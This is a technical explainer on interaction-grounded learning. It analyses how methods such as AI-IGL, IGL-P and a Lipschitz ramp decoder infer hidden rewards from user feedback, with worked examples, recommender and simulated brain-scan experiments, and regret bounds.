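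The proof sets ρ to 1/K for every action. This is correct if each context has one right answer and all answers are equally common, but it does not follow from the assumptions. An action that is right only one time in a hundred has a ρ(1 − ρ) of about 0.01 even if there are only three actions, so the learner would need far more data for it than the formula indicates.

### Digits and datasets

Xie and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits. The agent names the digit in an image and receives an image of another digit, three above its answer if it was right and three below if it was wrong. For example, an image of a 5 means the agent was right if it answered 2 and wrong if it answered 8. Hu and colleagues later used the same rule for action noise, but in this test it applies to every round.

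| Method | Feedback contains the action | Feedback contains only the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit with true rewards | 87.64% | 87.64% |
| AI-IGL | 83.63% | 86.14% |
| 2021 method | 9.18% | 86.13% |

When the feedback contains the action, the 2021 method does no better than guessing, while AI-IGL comes within about 4 percentage points of a learner that sees the rewards. When the feedback doesn't contain the action, the two methods perform equally well, so the weaker assumption did not reduce performance in this test.

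The larger test used 271 classification datasets, each with at least three classes and no class making up more than half of the examples. All methods used linear models. They trained on 90% of each dataset and were scored on the rest, over 20 trials.

| Average accuracy | All 271 datasets | The 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit with true rewards | 57.98% | 58.41% |
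| AI-IGL | 35.74% | 50.11% |
| Always the most common class | 25.28% | 22.57% |
| 2021 method | 15.65% | 11.91% |

The feedback in this test consisted of two numbers, the agent's answer and the latent reward, so the learner only had to find out that the second number mattered. The 2021 method could also have used the second number, but its score favours a policy that always gives the same answer, paired with a decoder that recognises that answer.

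AI-IGL needs a lot of data even with such simple feedback. On a dataset of 150 examples in three classes, the bandit with true rewards reached 89% accuracy, while AI-IGL reached 38%, hardly better than chance. Only 135 of the examples were for training, so each answer was tried at random about 45 times and was right about 15 times. On a dataset of a million examples in ten classes, AI-IGL reached 93.0% and the bandit 93.9%.

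Xie and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from 15 properties of a dataset whether AI-IGL would reach at least 70% of the bandit's accuracy. The most informative property was the number of examples per class. They also tried the total number of examples and that total divided by √K, but not the total divided by K³, which is the ratio in their guarantee. The experiment therefore confirms that more data per action helps, but it does not test how fast the data requirement grows with K. The classifier predicted success poorly for datasets with at most 1,000 examples per class, so a designer with little data cannot easily tell in advance whether the method will work.

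More data did not always help. On one dataset with a million examples in five classes, the bandit reached 30%, the same as always choosing the most common class, and AI-IGL reached only 12%. Among the large datasets, AI-IGL generally fell further behind the bandit where the bandit did badly. Xie and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels and leave open whether any method without rewards could avoid it. The covariance formula suggests a reason. If the context hardly predicts the reward, the gap f₁ − f₀ is small, and the decoder gets worse along with the policy. A bandit with true rewards needs no decoder, so only its policy gets worse.

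### The simulated brain scan

The number-guessing experiment had 666 rounds, each with three simulated brain events. The context was the recording of the imagined digit, and the feedback was a weighted average of two other recordings, one of seeing the guess and one of judging it.

| Noise in the feedback | AI-IGL | 2021 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.10% | 32.60% |
| 5% | 76.60% | 33.75% |
| 10% | 64.25% | 33.33% |

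Chance is 33.3%, so the 2021 method learned nothing. AI-IGL did much better at every noise level, but its score fell by 25 points from the lowest level to the highest. Its standard errors of about 4 points over 20 trials imply a standard deviation of 16 to 19 points between runs, so some runs must have produced a much worse device than the average.

A computer program generated the recordings for this experiment, which had no human participants. *Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation* (Ellis, Baldassano and colleagues, 2020) describes the program in detail. fMRI, or functional magnetic resonance imaging, measures brain activity through changes in the blood. The program estimates the properties of the noise in a real scan, such as how much the signal fluctuates over time, and generates new noise with similar properties. It then adds a signal that the user specifies.

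The real scans came from *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* (Bejjanki, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues, 2017). The 17 participants looked at faces and scenes, or rested while looking at a fixed point. They did not imagine digits or judge guesses, so the scans supplied the properties of the background noise, while the patterns for "8", "match" and "mismatch" came from the simulation.

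The experiment shows that AI-IGL can separate a verdict from a perceived digit when both are present in 64 noisy numbers, but it cannot show that a real scan of this patch contains a readable verdict. Xie and colleagues base that claim on earlier studies that found responses to numbers and to mismatches in this part of the brain. Collecting this much data would also be a burden for a real user. Each simulated event lasted 2 seconds, with a 7-second gap before the next, so 666 rounds of three events would take about five hours in a scanner.

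### When the feedback contains the context

Xie and colleagues built conditional independence into the simulated feedback by combining only the signals for seeing and judging the guess. A real scan would probably violate this assumption. The blood response to a brain event lasts more than ten seconds, so traces of the imagined digit would remain when the scanner records the judgement. People also have to keep the imagined digit in mind to compare it with the one on the screen.

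Such traces can lead AI-IGL to learn the wrong decoder. Suppose the second recording still shows the imagined digit, and consider only the rounds in which the device showed an 8. The predictor could return 1 when the first recording shows an imagined 7, and the decoder could return 1 when the second recording shows the same. Their covariance is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22, the same as for the correct pair, but this decoder treats an 8 as a success when the person had imagined a 7.

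With ten digits, the correct predictor and decoder would have a covariance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while a pair that both detect whether the imagined digit was odd or even would have a covariance of 0.25. AI-IGL would therefore choose the second pair and learn nothing about the person's verdict.

The 2021 score has the opposite weakness: traces of the context in the feedback do it little harm, but a trace of the action can make it completely wrong. A designer therefore has to judge whether the feedback carries stronger traces of the context or of the action. When the context includes the user's identity, AI-IGL's assumption fails if two users react differently to the same outcome of the same action.

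## Feedback that differs from person to person

In a recommender system, the context x is the user, the action a is the item shown, such as an article or picture, and the feedback y is what the user does next, such as clicking, pressing "like" or scrolling on. If two equally pleased users react differently, a decoder that doesn't take the user as input, such as ψ(y) or ψ(y, a), can infer the wrong reward for at least one of them. Maghakian and colleagues designed IGL-P (P for "personalized") to learn what each user's reactions mean.

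### One reaction, several meanings

Operators of recommender systems usually choose a weight for each reaction by hand and apply it to every user. In a conference talk, Maghakian and colleagues gave the example of Facebook in 2016, where a "like" counted 1 point and each of the other five emoji reactions, including "angry", counted 5.

Better weights would not help if users mean different things by the same reaction. Suppose one reader clicks on 60% of the articles that please her and 10% of the rest. Another clicks on 10% of the articles that please him and 60% of the rest, because he wants to argue in the comments. If there are equally many readers of each kind, they click on 35% of the articles that please them and 35% of the rest. A click then carries no information about whether an article pleased the reader unless the learner's input also identifies the reader. If it does, his clicks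 are as informative as hers.

It is hard to tell from the evidence that Maghakian and colleagues cite how common such differences are. They report that people in a laboratory study of news reading clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. In an earlier workshop paper, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (2022), Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues report that users disliked half of the content they clicked on, both in that study and in one of Spotify listeners. The news study, *Between Clicks and Satisfaction* (2018), describes how people often click on an article, read it and find that it isn't what they wanted. That makes clicks unreliable for everybody, which is a different problem from clicks meaning different things for different people.

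Reading time is no more reliable, since it also depends on the article. According to the workshop paper, the industry still counts a click as meaningful if the user stays for at least 30 seconds.

The evidence on age concerns differences in how often people click, not in what a click means. In *The Impact of Demographics (Age and Gender) and Other User-Characteristics*, Beel, Langer and colleagues (2013) analysed 37,572 recommendations of research papers to 1,028 users. Users aged 20 to 24 clicked on 2.73% of them and users aged 50 to 54 on 9.26%, but the paper's percentages imply that these groups had only about 43 and 26 users. Click rates also rose with the number of recommendation sets a user had received, from 4.13% after one set to 9.91% after 21 to 50, so age may not be the only cause. Men and women clicked about equally often.

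There is better evidence that existing systems serve some groups worse than others. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2022) found that recommendations become steadily less useful as users get older and are less useful to women than to men. Maghakian and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these groups use the systems. That is plausible, but these studies did not measure how many people use the same reaction to mean opposite things.

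### The same reaction to every pleasing item

IGL-P assumes that the item provides no further information about the reaction once the user and the latent reward are known:

P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | x, r)

If a reader shares 30% of the poems that please her, she must also share 30% of the football reports that please her just as much. Another reader may share nothing and instead show pleasure by reading to the end.

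This premise rules out AI-IGL's technique of swapping feedback between rounds and testing whether a decoder can detect the swap, because a swap between two users would mix their different ways of signalling reward. The learner therefore needs a check that works within a single round. Maghakian and colleagues have it predict which item the user saw, given the user and the reaction. They call this **inverse kinematics**, after the robotics calculation that recovers a robot's movement from its resulting position.

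The prediction task needs no human labels because the system knows which item it displayed. Under the premise, a reaction can help predict the item only through what it reveals about the reward. If a user shrugs at almost everything, a shrug leaves many items possible, while a pleased reaction narrows them to the few that could have caused it.

### From Bayes' rule to a test for indifference

The **prior**, P(a | x), is the probability that the system shows item a to user x. The **posterior**, P(a | x, y), is the probability that the system showed item a, given user x's reaction y. Four steps connect the posterior to the reward.

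1. Bayes' rule gives P(a | x, y) = P(a | x) · P(y | x, a) / P(y | x).
2. Splitting the middle term by reward gives P(y | x, a) = Σ P(y | x, a, r) · P(r | x, a), where the sum runs over the possible rewards r.
3. The premise allows us to replace P(y | x, a, r) with P(y | x, r).
4. Bayes' rule, applied again, turns P(y | x, r) / P(y | x) into P(r | x, y) / P(r | x).

The result is

P(a | x, y) = Σ P(r | x, y) · [P(a | x) · P(r | x, a) / P(r | x)]

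The factor P(r | x, y) is a reward decoder, since it gives the probability of each reward given this user's reaction. The term in brackets is the probability of each item if that reward occurred.

A learner can estimate the left side from its records, but that estimate does not determine the two factors on the right. Swapping the names of the rewards for a single user leaves the sum unchanged, so the mirror problem now arises separately for each user. The relative sizes of the two factors are also undetermined. Maghakian and colleagues therefore assume that every user is indifferent (r = 0) more than half the time when the system picks items at random, and that each user's reaction reveals the reward without error, so P(r | x, y) is always 0 or 1.

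Only one term of the sum then remains. If the user was indifferent, it is

P(a | x, y) = P(a | x) · P(r = 0 | x, a) / P(r = 0 | x) < 2 · P(a | x)

because P(r = 0 | x, a) is at most 1 and P(r = 0 | x) is more than 1/2. So whenever the posterior of the displayed item is more than twice its prior, the reaction was not indifference.

A rare reaction can still fail this test. If somebody accidentally taps the screen once in a hundred rounds, whatever is on it, the tap is equally likely after every item, so the posterior equals the prior.

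### Five items, one of them liked

Suppose the system shows a user one of five pictures at random, and the user likes only the third. Each picture has a prior of 0.2, so the test requires a posterior above 0.4. This user clicks on the picture she likes and scrolls past the others.

| Reaction | Pictures that could have caused it | Posterior of each | Compared with the prior | Decoded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
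| Click | The third | 1 | 5 times | 1 |
| Scroll | The other four | 0.25 | 1.25 times | 0 |

A second user likes the same picture, the third, but leaves it on the screen and clicks the other four away. If he clicks, the posterior probability is 0.25 for each of those four pictures, and if he doesn't, it is 1 for the third. The learner decodes both users' feedback correctly without being told what a click means.

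If a user likes two of the five pictures, each of them has a posterior of 1/2 when he is pleased, which still passes. If he likes three, each has a posterior of only 1/3 when he is pleased, while the other two have a posterior of 1/2 each when he is indifferent. The learner then mistakes his indifference for pleasure and shows him the two pictures he does not care about.

The test can also miss real pleasure when taste varies from day to day. Suppose a user enjoys the third picture half the time and each of the others a fifth of the time. After a pleased reaction, the posterior of the third is 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.38, which is below 0.4, so the learner never records a reward. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* points out that the analysis of IGL-P covers only deterministic rewards, and that small errors in an estimated posterior can flip the result of a test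 with a sharp cutoff. The paper replaces the test with a gradual one and proves regret bounds.

### Learning while the system runs

In practice the learner does not know the posterior, so it trains a classifier to predict the item from the user and the reaction. Each round of IGL-P with two reward values has five steps:

1. Observe the user and show one of K items.
2. Observe the reaction.
3. Ask the classifier for the probability of the displayed item. If K times this probability is more than 2, set the decoded reward to 1, and otherwise to 0.
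4. Pass the user, the item and the decoded reward to an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm, which updates the policy.
5. Train the classifier on this round, with the displayed item as the correct answer.

The test would fail under a good policy. Suppose the system already shows the liked picture 80% of the time and each of the other four 5% of the time. After pleasure, the posterior for the liked picture is 1, only 1.25 times its prior of 0.8. After indifference, the posterior for each of the other four is 0.25, five times its prior of 0.05. The learner would therefore mistake indifference for pleasure, and would do so more certainly as the policy improved.

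Maghakian and colleagues avoid this with importance weighting, which makes the records look as if the system had chosen at random. Each round counts 1 / (K · P(a | x)) times in the classifier's training. In 100 rounds, the 80 with the liked picture count 0.25 times each, or 20 in total. Each of the other four pictures appears in 5 rounds, which count 4 times each, also 20 in total.

### Accidental clicks and long articles

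People sometimes click by accident, so their reactions do not always match the reward. The method tolerates some of these errors. Suppose the first user always clicks on the third picture and accidentally clicks on each of the other four 20% of the time. After a click, the posterior of the third picture is 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.56, which passes, and each other picture has a posterior of 0.11, so the accidental clicks get a decoded reward of 0. At an accident rate of 40%, the posterior of the third picture falls to 0.38 and the learner no longer detects any reward.

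Reactions that depend on the item are more harmful, because the test flags any item that draws a distinctive reaction. Suppose a reader likes none of five articles but spends more than two minutes on the only long one. The posterior probability of that article given a long stay is then 1, so the learner decodes a reward of 1 and goes on to recommend long articles. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can depend on content in practice, but they hope that a limited dependence on both user and item is learnable.

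### Why two reward values were too few

When Maghakian and colleagues ran the two-value version on data from a real product, it sometimes maximised plainly negative reactions. This follows from the derivation, since the test detects that a user was not indifferent, and the two-value version treats everything other than indifference as pleasure. Most people ignore most of what they see, so a negative reaction can be as hard to provoke as a positive one.

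Suppose the user of the five pictures likes the third, hates the fifth and ignores the rest. She is indifferent to three pictures in five, so the assumption about rare rewards holds. Her pleased reaction has a posterior of 1 for the third picture, and her annoyed reaction has a posterior of 1 for the fifth. Both reactions get a decoded reward of 1, so a policy that alternates between the two pictures gets a decoded reward of 1 every time, even though it annoys her as often as it pleases her.

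Maghakian and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with five possible reactions: like, dislike, click, skip and none. The two-value version improved steadily when the simulated users were either satisfied or not, but it swung between pleasing and annoying them when dissatisfaction and indifference were separate states with separate reactions.

"Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning" concluded that a recommender needs at least three reward values: 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction. Predicting the displayed item from the user's behaviour separates indifference from the other two, but it can't tell satisfaction from dissatisfaction, because both are rare and both depend on the item.

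### A reaction that is never praise

To separate them, IGL-P needs the designer to specify a "definitely negative" signal, one that satisfied users never give and dissatisfied users give at least sometimes. A "dislike" button is the obvious choice. Most dissatisfied users will not press it, so the absence of a dislike is weak evidence of satisfaction.

Let α be the share of dissatisfied reactions that carry the signal. The method assigns

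- 0 if the posterior of the displayed item is at most twice its prior,
- −1/α if the posterior is higher and the signal is present,
- 1 if the posterior is higher and the signal is absent.

If one annoyed user in five presses "dislike", α is 0.2 and each dislike counts as −5. An item that annoys users then gets −5 in a fifth of the rounds and +1 in the rest, where the user silently skips it. Its average is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The dislikes outweigh the skips, so the learner avoids the item.

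The average is −α rather than −1, so the correction is incomplete. With α at 0.2, each dislike would have to count −9 to bring the average down to −1. If every user either likes, ignores or dislikes an item for certain, the ranking is still correct, because −0.2 is below 0. But the ranking can be wrong when the system can't tell two kinds of user apart. Suppose an item pleases 20% of users and annoys 60%, so its true average reward is −0.4. Its decoded average is 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the learner would rank it above an item that everybody ignores.

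The designer also has to choose α without seeing how many annoyed users stay silent. If a user's true rate of pressing "dislike" is q, an item that annoys this user gets an average decoded reward of

1 − q − q/α

Suppose one user presses the button half the time when annoyed and another only a tenth of the time, and the designer sets α to the average, 0.3. An annoying item gets a reward of −1.17 for the first user and +0.57 for the second, so the learner will avoid annoying items for the first user and seek them out for the second.

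Maghakian and colleagues assume the same α for everybody. This conflicts with their own motivation, since they cite a finding that men are more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube. Their method allows for differences between people in every reaction except the one it uses to interpret the others.

The signal also brings back some of the explicit feedback that interaction-grounded learning was meant to avoid. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* lists access to some negatively labelled interactions among the method's assumptions, while the conference talk named only two conditions, rare rewards and consistent users. The method needs little labelling, since nobody has to label good outcomes or rate how bad the others were, and it needs no calibration session. But the interface would need a "dislike" button or an equally unambiguous signal. A "definitely positive"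 signal would also work.

In the simulation with five reactions, the three-value version learned quickly when users pressed "dislike" in 20% of annoying rounds and skipped in the other 80%. With fewer dislikes it learned more slowly but eventually performed well. The simulation favoured the method because each reaction belonged to exactly one reward value, so a skip always meant annoyance and never a lack of interest.

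### Opposite vocabularies

Maghakian and colleagues tested whether the method can learn codes that differ between users with Covertype, a dataset for classifying the type of forest on a plot of land. They assigned each example to one of 100 simulated users, who answered the agent's guess with one of 100 words. Half the words were "good" and half "bad". Half the users said good words after right guesses and bad words after wrong ones, and the other half did the opposite. They based this design on how words change meaning over time, as "terrific" once meant "terrifying".

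Across all users, every word was as likely after a right guess as after a wrong one, so a decoder that ignored the user would have learned nothing. IGL-P received each user's number but not which half the user belonged to. Its classifier represented each user and each word as a point in a plane. After training, the users formed two cleanly separated groups, and so did the words.

This shows that the method can discover a difference in codes without being told about it. However, there were only two codes, and one was the exact reverse of the other, so the learner could combine the records of 50 users to learn each code. It would have much less data for each code if every user had a different one.

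### News readers on Facebook

The second experiment, on fairness between groups, used the posts that ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and *The New York Times* published on Facebook between May and November 2016. The data contain only totals for each post, such as the number of comments or "angry" reactions, so Maghakian and colleagues simulated five types of reader, one for each outlet. They used the totals and the outlet to estimate whether readers had a positive, neutral or negative experience of a post, and treated this estimate as the reward. They then drew each simulated reaction from fixed probabilities that depended on the type of reader and the reward.

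IGL-P with three reward values used the "angry" reaction as its definitely negative signal. The baselines were two contextual bandits with rewards modelled on those Facebook had used, one for emoji reactions other than "like" and the other for comments.

The two bandits' results depended heavily on the audience. CBS and CNN readers used many of the emoji to express dissatisfaction, so the emoji bandit maximised their dissatisfaction. The comment bandit did well for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC, Fox and *The New York Times*. IGL-P consistently found posts that all five groups enjoyed, and the groups differed little in how many good and bad recommendations they received.

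The experiment shows how one fixed reward can serve one group and harm another. It is weaker evidence for personal decoders, because IGL-P had two other advantages. The simulation satisfied IGL-P's premise by design, since reactions depended only on the reader type and the reward. IGL-P also had the information that "angry" was negative, while the emoji bandit counted it as a success. A third bandit that subtracted points for "angry" would have shown how much of the improvement came from that information alone. "Angry" also may not always be negative, since a reader may be glad to have read a report about an injustice and angry about what it describes.

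### Picture recommendations in Windows

The most realistic evidence comes from a picture recommender with hundreds of millions of users, which Microsoft Research identifies as Windows Spotlight. Users could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The existing system was a contextual bandit with a carefully tuned, hand-made reward. According to the workshop paper, the system's designers had used about ten times as much historical data as IGL-P had, which learned from millions of interactions over a period of days.

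Maghakian and colleagues report two comparisons from different dates. The percentages below are changes relative to a baseline, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First period** | | | |
| IGL-P, two values | +0.5% (−7.4 to +9.1) | −5.1% (−8.6 to −1.2) | +33.7% (+14.1 to +55.7) |
| IGL-P, three values | +6.7% (−0.1 to +15.2) | +2.9% (−1.5 to +5.4) | +7.2% (−24.9 to +27.4) |
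| **Second period** | | | |
| IGL-P, three values | +1.0% (0.0 to +2.0) | +2.6% (+0.6 to +4.9) | −8.2% (−11.0 to −4.5) |
| Bandit rewarded for clicks | −2.1% (−3.2 to −1.0) | −4.1% (−6.5 to −2.3) | +31.1% (+23.4 to +34.8) |

In the first period, the two-value version drew fewer likes and a third more dislikes than the existing system, which was the baseline. This confirms that the problem in the simulation also occurs with real users. The three-value version did not differ clearly from the existing system in any column. Matching a hand-tuned reward with so much less data is a good result, though the interval for dislikes includes both a quarter fewer and a quarter more.

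The baseline for the second period is uncertain. The paper says it is the click bandit, but the table gives the click bandit 31% more dislikes than the baseline, so the existing system is more likely. If so, IGL-P did slightly better than the existing system in that period, which may be why the paper calls the two equivalent in one place and says in another that IGL-P outperforms the hand-made reward. Whichever baseline was used, the last two rows show that IGL-P drew about 30% fewer dislikes than the click bandit and, more surprisingly, about 3% more clicks.

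These figures count more clicks, more likes and fewer dislikes as success, as if each reaction meant the same thing to everybody. No other measure was available because the latent rewards were unknown, but this one cannot show whether the personal decoders were right. If some users click on pictures that annoy them, a system that interpreted their clicks correctly would get fewer clicks and score worse. The drop in dislikes also comes partly from the training signal, which the click bandit did not receive. The workshop paper suggests judging such systems by later behaviour with an obvious meaning, such as whether people renew a subscription. Renewal would be a more convincing test for a paid service than for pictures on a computer screen.

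### Later recommenders

Recent work on recommenders often tries to infer something hidden about the user, but it usually fixes the meaning of the feedback in advance. *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn a latent reward from people's past choices and ratings. The system is tested on picking out the next item with positive feedback from a set of random alternatives, so the designer has already decided which feedback is positive. *Fairness Begins with State* (2026) treats a user's true preferences as hidden behind the effects of an item's popularity. It cleans up the system's representation of the user, then takes the user's feedback as the reward. Neither approach would handle the reader who clicks on what annoys him.

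Research on the premise behind IGL-P has moved towards conversations. Zhang and colleagues tested their multi-step method on about 3,700 dialogues in which an agent asks a clarifying question and then books a restaurant or a cinema ticket. The average reward rose to 0.95, where 1 would mean a correct booking every time. A language model wrote the incorrect questions and bookings that the agent had to avoid, so the test resembles the Covertype simulation more than the Windows data.

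## Regret guarantees for person-specific feedback, over one step and several

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* replaces IGL-P's sharp cutoff with a ramp. Mengxiao Zhang, Yuheng Zhang, Haipeng Luo and Paul Mineiro used the ramp to prove the first regret bounds for feedback that differs from person to person.

### From a cutoff to a ramp

Suppose the agent has ten actions. One satisfies the user 80% of the time, three do so 40% of the time and the other six never do, so the average rewards add up to 2. The agent picks an action at random, and the user's reaction reveals the reward without error. After a good outcome, the posterior of an action (the probability that the agent took it, given the user and the reaction) is its average reward divided by the total of 2. After a bad outcome, it is the action's failure rate divided by the total failure rate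 of 8.

| Action | Average reward | Posterior after a good outcome | Posterior after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best one | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Each of the next three | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The designer supplies an upper limit α on the sum of the average rewards and a lower limit θ on the average reward of the best action, here α = 2 and θ = 0.8. No posterior can exceed 1/(K − α) = 0.125 after a bad outcome, while the posterior of the best action is at least θ/α = 0.4 after a good one. With exact posteriors, a cutoff at 0.4 would record every reward that the best action earned and none after a bad outcome.

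But the learner has to estimate the posterior from a limited number of rounds, and the best action lies exactly on the cutoff. If the estimate is 0.401, the learner records all of this action's rewards. If it is 0.399, the learner records none of them, and the action's apparent value drops from 0.8 to 0. More data shrinks the error, but even a tiny error can put the estimate below the cutoff.

The ramp removes this jump. It starts halfway between the two limits and reaches 1 at the upper one. Half the distance between them is

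σ = ½ · [θ/α − 1/(K − α)] = ½ · (0.4 − 0.125) = 0.1375

so the ramp runs from 0.2625 to 0.4. If h is the estimated posterior of the action that the agent took, the decoded reward is

- 0 if h is below 0.2625,
- (h − 0.2625) / 0.1375 if h is between 0.2625 and 0.4,
- 1 if h is 0.4 or more.

An estimate of 0.399 now gives a decoded reward of 0.993. In general, an error of e in the posterior changes the decoded reward by at most e/σ, or about 7.3e in this example. Functions with such a limit on their steepness are called Lipschitz, hence the ramp's name, the **Lipschitz reward estimator**.

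A sharp cutoff at 0.2625 would also tolerate small errors about the best action, but small errors would still make the decoded reward jump between 0 and 1 for any action whose posterior is near 0.2625. The ramp prevents these jumps for every action.

Using α and θ also helps with the user whose taste in pictures varied from day to day. The posterior for this user's favourite was 0.38, just below IGL-P's cutoff. With α = 1.3 and θ = 0.5, which match the user's average rewards, the ramp reaches 1 at 0.38, so the learner records the reward.

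### Why a decoder that is too low still finds the best policy

With exact posteriors, the decoded reward is never higher than the true reward, and for the best action the two are equal. There are three cases:

1. If the outcome was bad, every posterior is at most 1/(K − α). This is below the start of the ramp, so the decoded reward is 0.
2. If the outcome was good, the true reward is 1, and the decoded reward cannot exceed 1.
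3. If the outcome was good and the agent took the best action, the posterior is at least θ/α, so the decoded reward is 1.

In the example, the best action has a posterior of 0.4 when rewarded, which gives a decoded reward of 1, while a second-best action has a posterior of 0.2 when rewarded, which gives a decoded reward of 0. The average decoded reward is therefore 0.8 for the best action and 0 for the other nine, although three of those nine have a true average reward of 0.4.

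These underestimates do not prevent the learner from finding the best policy. Let D(π) be a policy's average decoded reward, π* the optimal policy and π̂ the policy with the highest decoded reward. Then

V(π̂) ≥ D(π̂) ≥ D(π*) = V(π*)

Decoded rewards are never too high, so the true reward of π̂ is at least its decoded reward. Since π̂ maximises decoded reward, its decoded reward is at least that of the optimal policy. The optimal policy's decoded reward equals its true reward, because decoded rewards are exact for the best action in every context. So π̂ earns as much true reward as the optimal policy. However, the learner cannot rank the other actions. If the best of ten items in a shop sold out, the decoded rewards would not show that three of the remaining nine were worth offering.

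### Conditions on the user and the models

The proof keeps IGL-P's premise that the reaction depends only on the user and the reward. It also requires the learner's models to include the true average rewards and a decoder that never makes a mistake. Finally, the limits α and θ must hold for every user, with α below K/2 and

θ > α / (K − α)

This inequality puts the upper limit θ/α above the lower limit 1/(K − α), which leaves room for the ramp. The more actions a user likes on average, the more reliably their favourite has to please them. With ten actions, θ has to exceed 0.25 when α = 2, 0.67 when α = 4, and 0.96 when α = 4.9.

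Someone who is equally pleased with every action violates this condition harmlessly, because each posterior is 1/K, the decoded reward is always 0, and the agent's choice doesn't matter. But if someone likes seven songs out of ten, each of the other three has a posterior of 0.33 after a bad reaction, so the ramp from the example would give those three a decoded reward of about 0.5 and the seven liked songs 0.

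### Two algorithms with the same bound

The simpler algorithm explores first and then exploits:

1. Act at random for 2n rounds.
2. Use the first n rounds to fit the posterior. Each combination of a reward function and a decoder implies a posterior, and the program picks the combination that best predicts the actions taken.
3. Use the ramp to decode the rewards of the other n rounds, and find the policy with the highest importance-weighted average.
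4. Follow this policy in all remaining rounds.

If there are N combinations to choose from, the policy falls short of the best one by at most about (K/σ) · √(log(N · T) / n), apart from a constant factor. Over T rounds, regret is therefore at most about

2n + T · (K/σ) · √(log(N · T) / n)

and with the best choice of n it is proportional to

T^(2/3) · (K/σ)^(2/3) · log(N · T)^(1/3)

E2G, the 2021 algorithm for feedback that depends only on the reward, also has a bound that grows as T^(2/3). Multiplying the number of actions by eight doubles E2G's bound but quadruples this one if σ stays the same. This bound also grows when users like more of the actions. Going from one right answer in ten to four lowers σ from 0.44 to 0.042, which makes the bound nearly five times as large.

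The other algorithm acts at random for n rounds, fits the posterior, and then keeps improving its policy while it serves the user. In each later round, a regression model predicts the decoded reward of every action. The agent chooses among them by **inverse-gap weighting**, which gives every action except the leading one the probability

1 / (K + γ · gap)

Here the gap is the difference between the action's prediction and the highest one, and the action with the highest prediction gets the remaining probability. With K = 10 and γ = 100, an action with a gap of 0.05 has a probability of 6.7%, and one with a gap of 0.5 has a probability of 1.7%. In the experiments, γ was √(K · t) in round t, so it reached 100 in round 1,000, and the agent explored less over time. After each reaction, the agent uses the ramp to decode the reward and updates the regression model.

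The regret bound of this algorithm has two parts. One is the regret of an ordinary contextual bandit, which grows as √T for a finite set of models. The other is the regret from decoding, which has the same T^(2/3) form as before because the algorithm still needs a period of random actions to fit the posterior. The proof also assumes that the regression models include the function that gives the average decoded reward. The researchers did not prove a lower bound, so another method might have regret that grows more slowly.

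### Digit images and chat replies

The first test used images of handwritten digits. After a right answer, the agent received an image of the next digit up from the one it had been shown, and after a wrong answer, the next digit down, with 9 and 0 treated as neighbours. An image of a 5 therefore meant "right" if the agent had been shown a 4 and "wrong" if it had been shown a 6. There were 60,000 rounds and four runs of each version. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

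| Algorithm | Decoder | Average reward while learning | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, then exploit | Cutoff | 0.614 (0.012) | 72.6% (1.5) |
| Explore, then exploit | Ramp | 0.638 (0.042) | 75.9% (4.9) |
| Inverse-gap weighting | Cutoff | 0.718 (0.006) | 89.4% (4.0) |
| Inverse-gap weighting | Ramp | 0.740 (0.022) | 90.3% (3.7) |

Inverse-gap weighting was about 15 percentage points more accurate, although the two algorithms have the same bound. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* also concludes that the ramp beats the cutoff "by a clear margin", but the table does not support this, because the differences in accuracy of 3.3 and 0.9 points are well within the variation between the four runs of each version.

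A large difference was unlikely in this task. A right answer has a posterior of 1 and a wrong one 1/9, so the cutoffs the researchers tried, between 1/3 and 0.65, leave plenty of room for error on both sides. A task where the best action only sometimes succeeds would have been a better test of the ramp.

The second test used 20,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. For each question, a large language model wrote one good answer and a much smaller one wrote four bad answers. The large model also simulated the user, and was instructed to reply as someone satisfied with the good answer and dissatisfied with the bad ones. The agent picked one of the five answers, and its only feedback was the simulated user's reply. It used 10,000 questions to fit the posterior and 10,000 to learn a policy. The paper reports that the agent learned effectively and that the decoded reward stayed below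 the true one, as the theory predicts.

It is hard to tell how much of this the agent learned from the messages. Both of its models started from Llama 3, a language model that can already recognise praise and complaints. The researchers instructed the policy model to assess whether an answer is good, and a model of this size can probably tell many of the small model's answers from the large model's without any feedback. They did not report how well the policy model did before training, which would have shown how much it learned.

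The simulated user also saw the answer before replying. A complaint can therefore mention what was wrong with it, which violates the premise that the reaction does not depend on the action. If only one of the five answers is about Lyon and the user replies "I asked about Paris, not Lyon", that answer's posterior is 1, and the ramp records the complaint as a reward. The decoded reward stayed below the true one on average, so such cases cannot have dominated the results, but real users often say exactly what is wrong.

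### Decoding the reward after several steps

In 2026, Zhang and the same three colleagues extended the ramp to episodes with several steps, in which the user reacts only at the end. The agent first learns which final states it can reach, then decodes the reactions in each, and finally learns a policy.

The agent saves every policy it tries while training to reach a final state with the made-up reward for arriving there. It then runs policies picked at random from this set and counts how often it reaches the state. It keeps the state if it arrives in at least a fraction 4ε of episodes, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. With high probability, no policy could reach a discarded state in more than a fraction 6ε of episodes, so ignoring discarded states loses little reward. If ε is 0.01, these fractions are 4% and 6%.

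In each remaining state, the agent chooses its final action at random, records the reactions and fits a separate posterior, because the same reaction may mean different things in different states.

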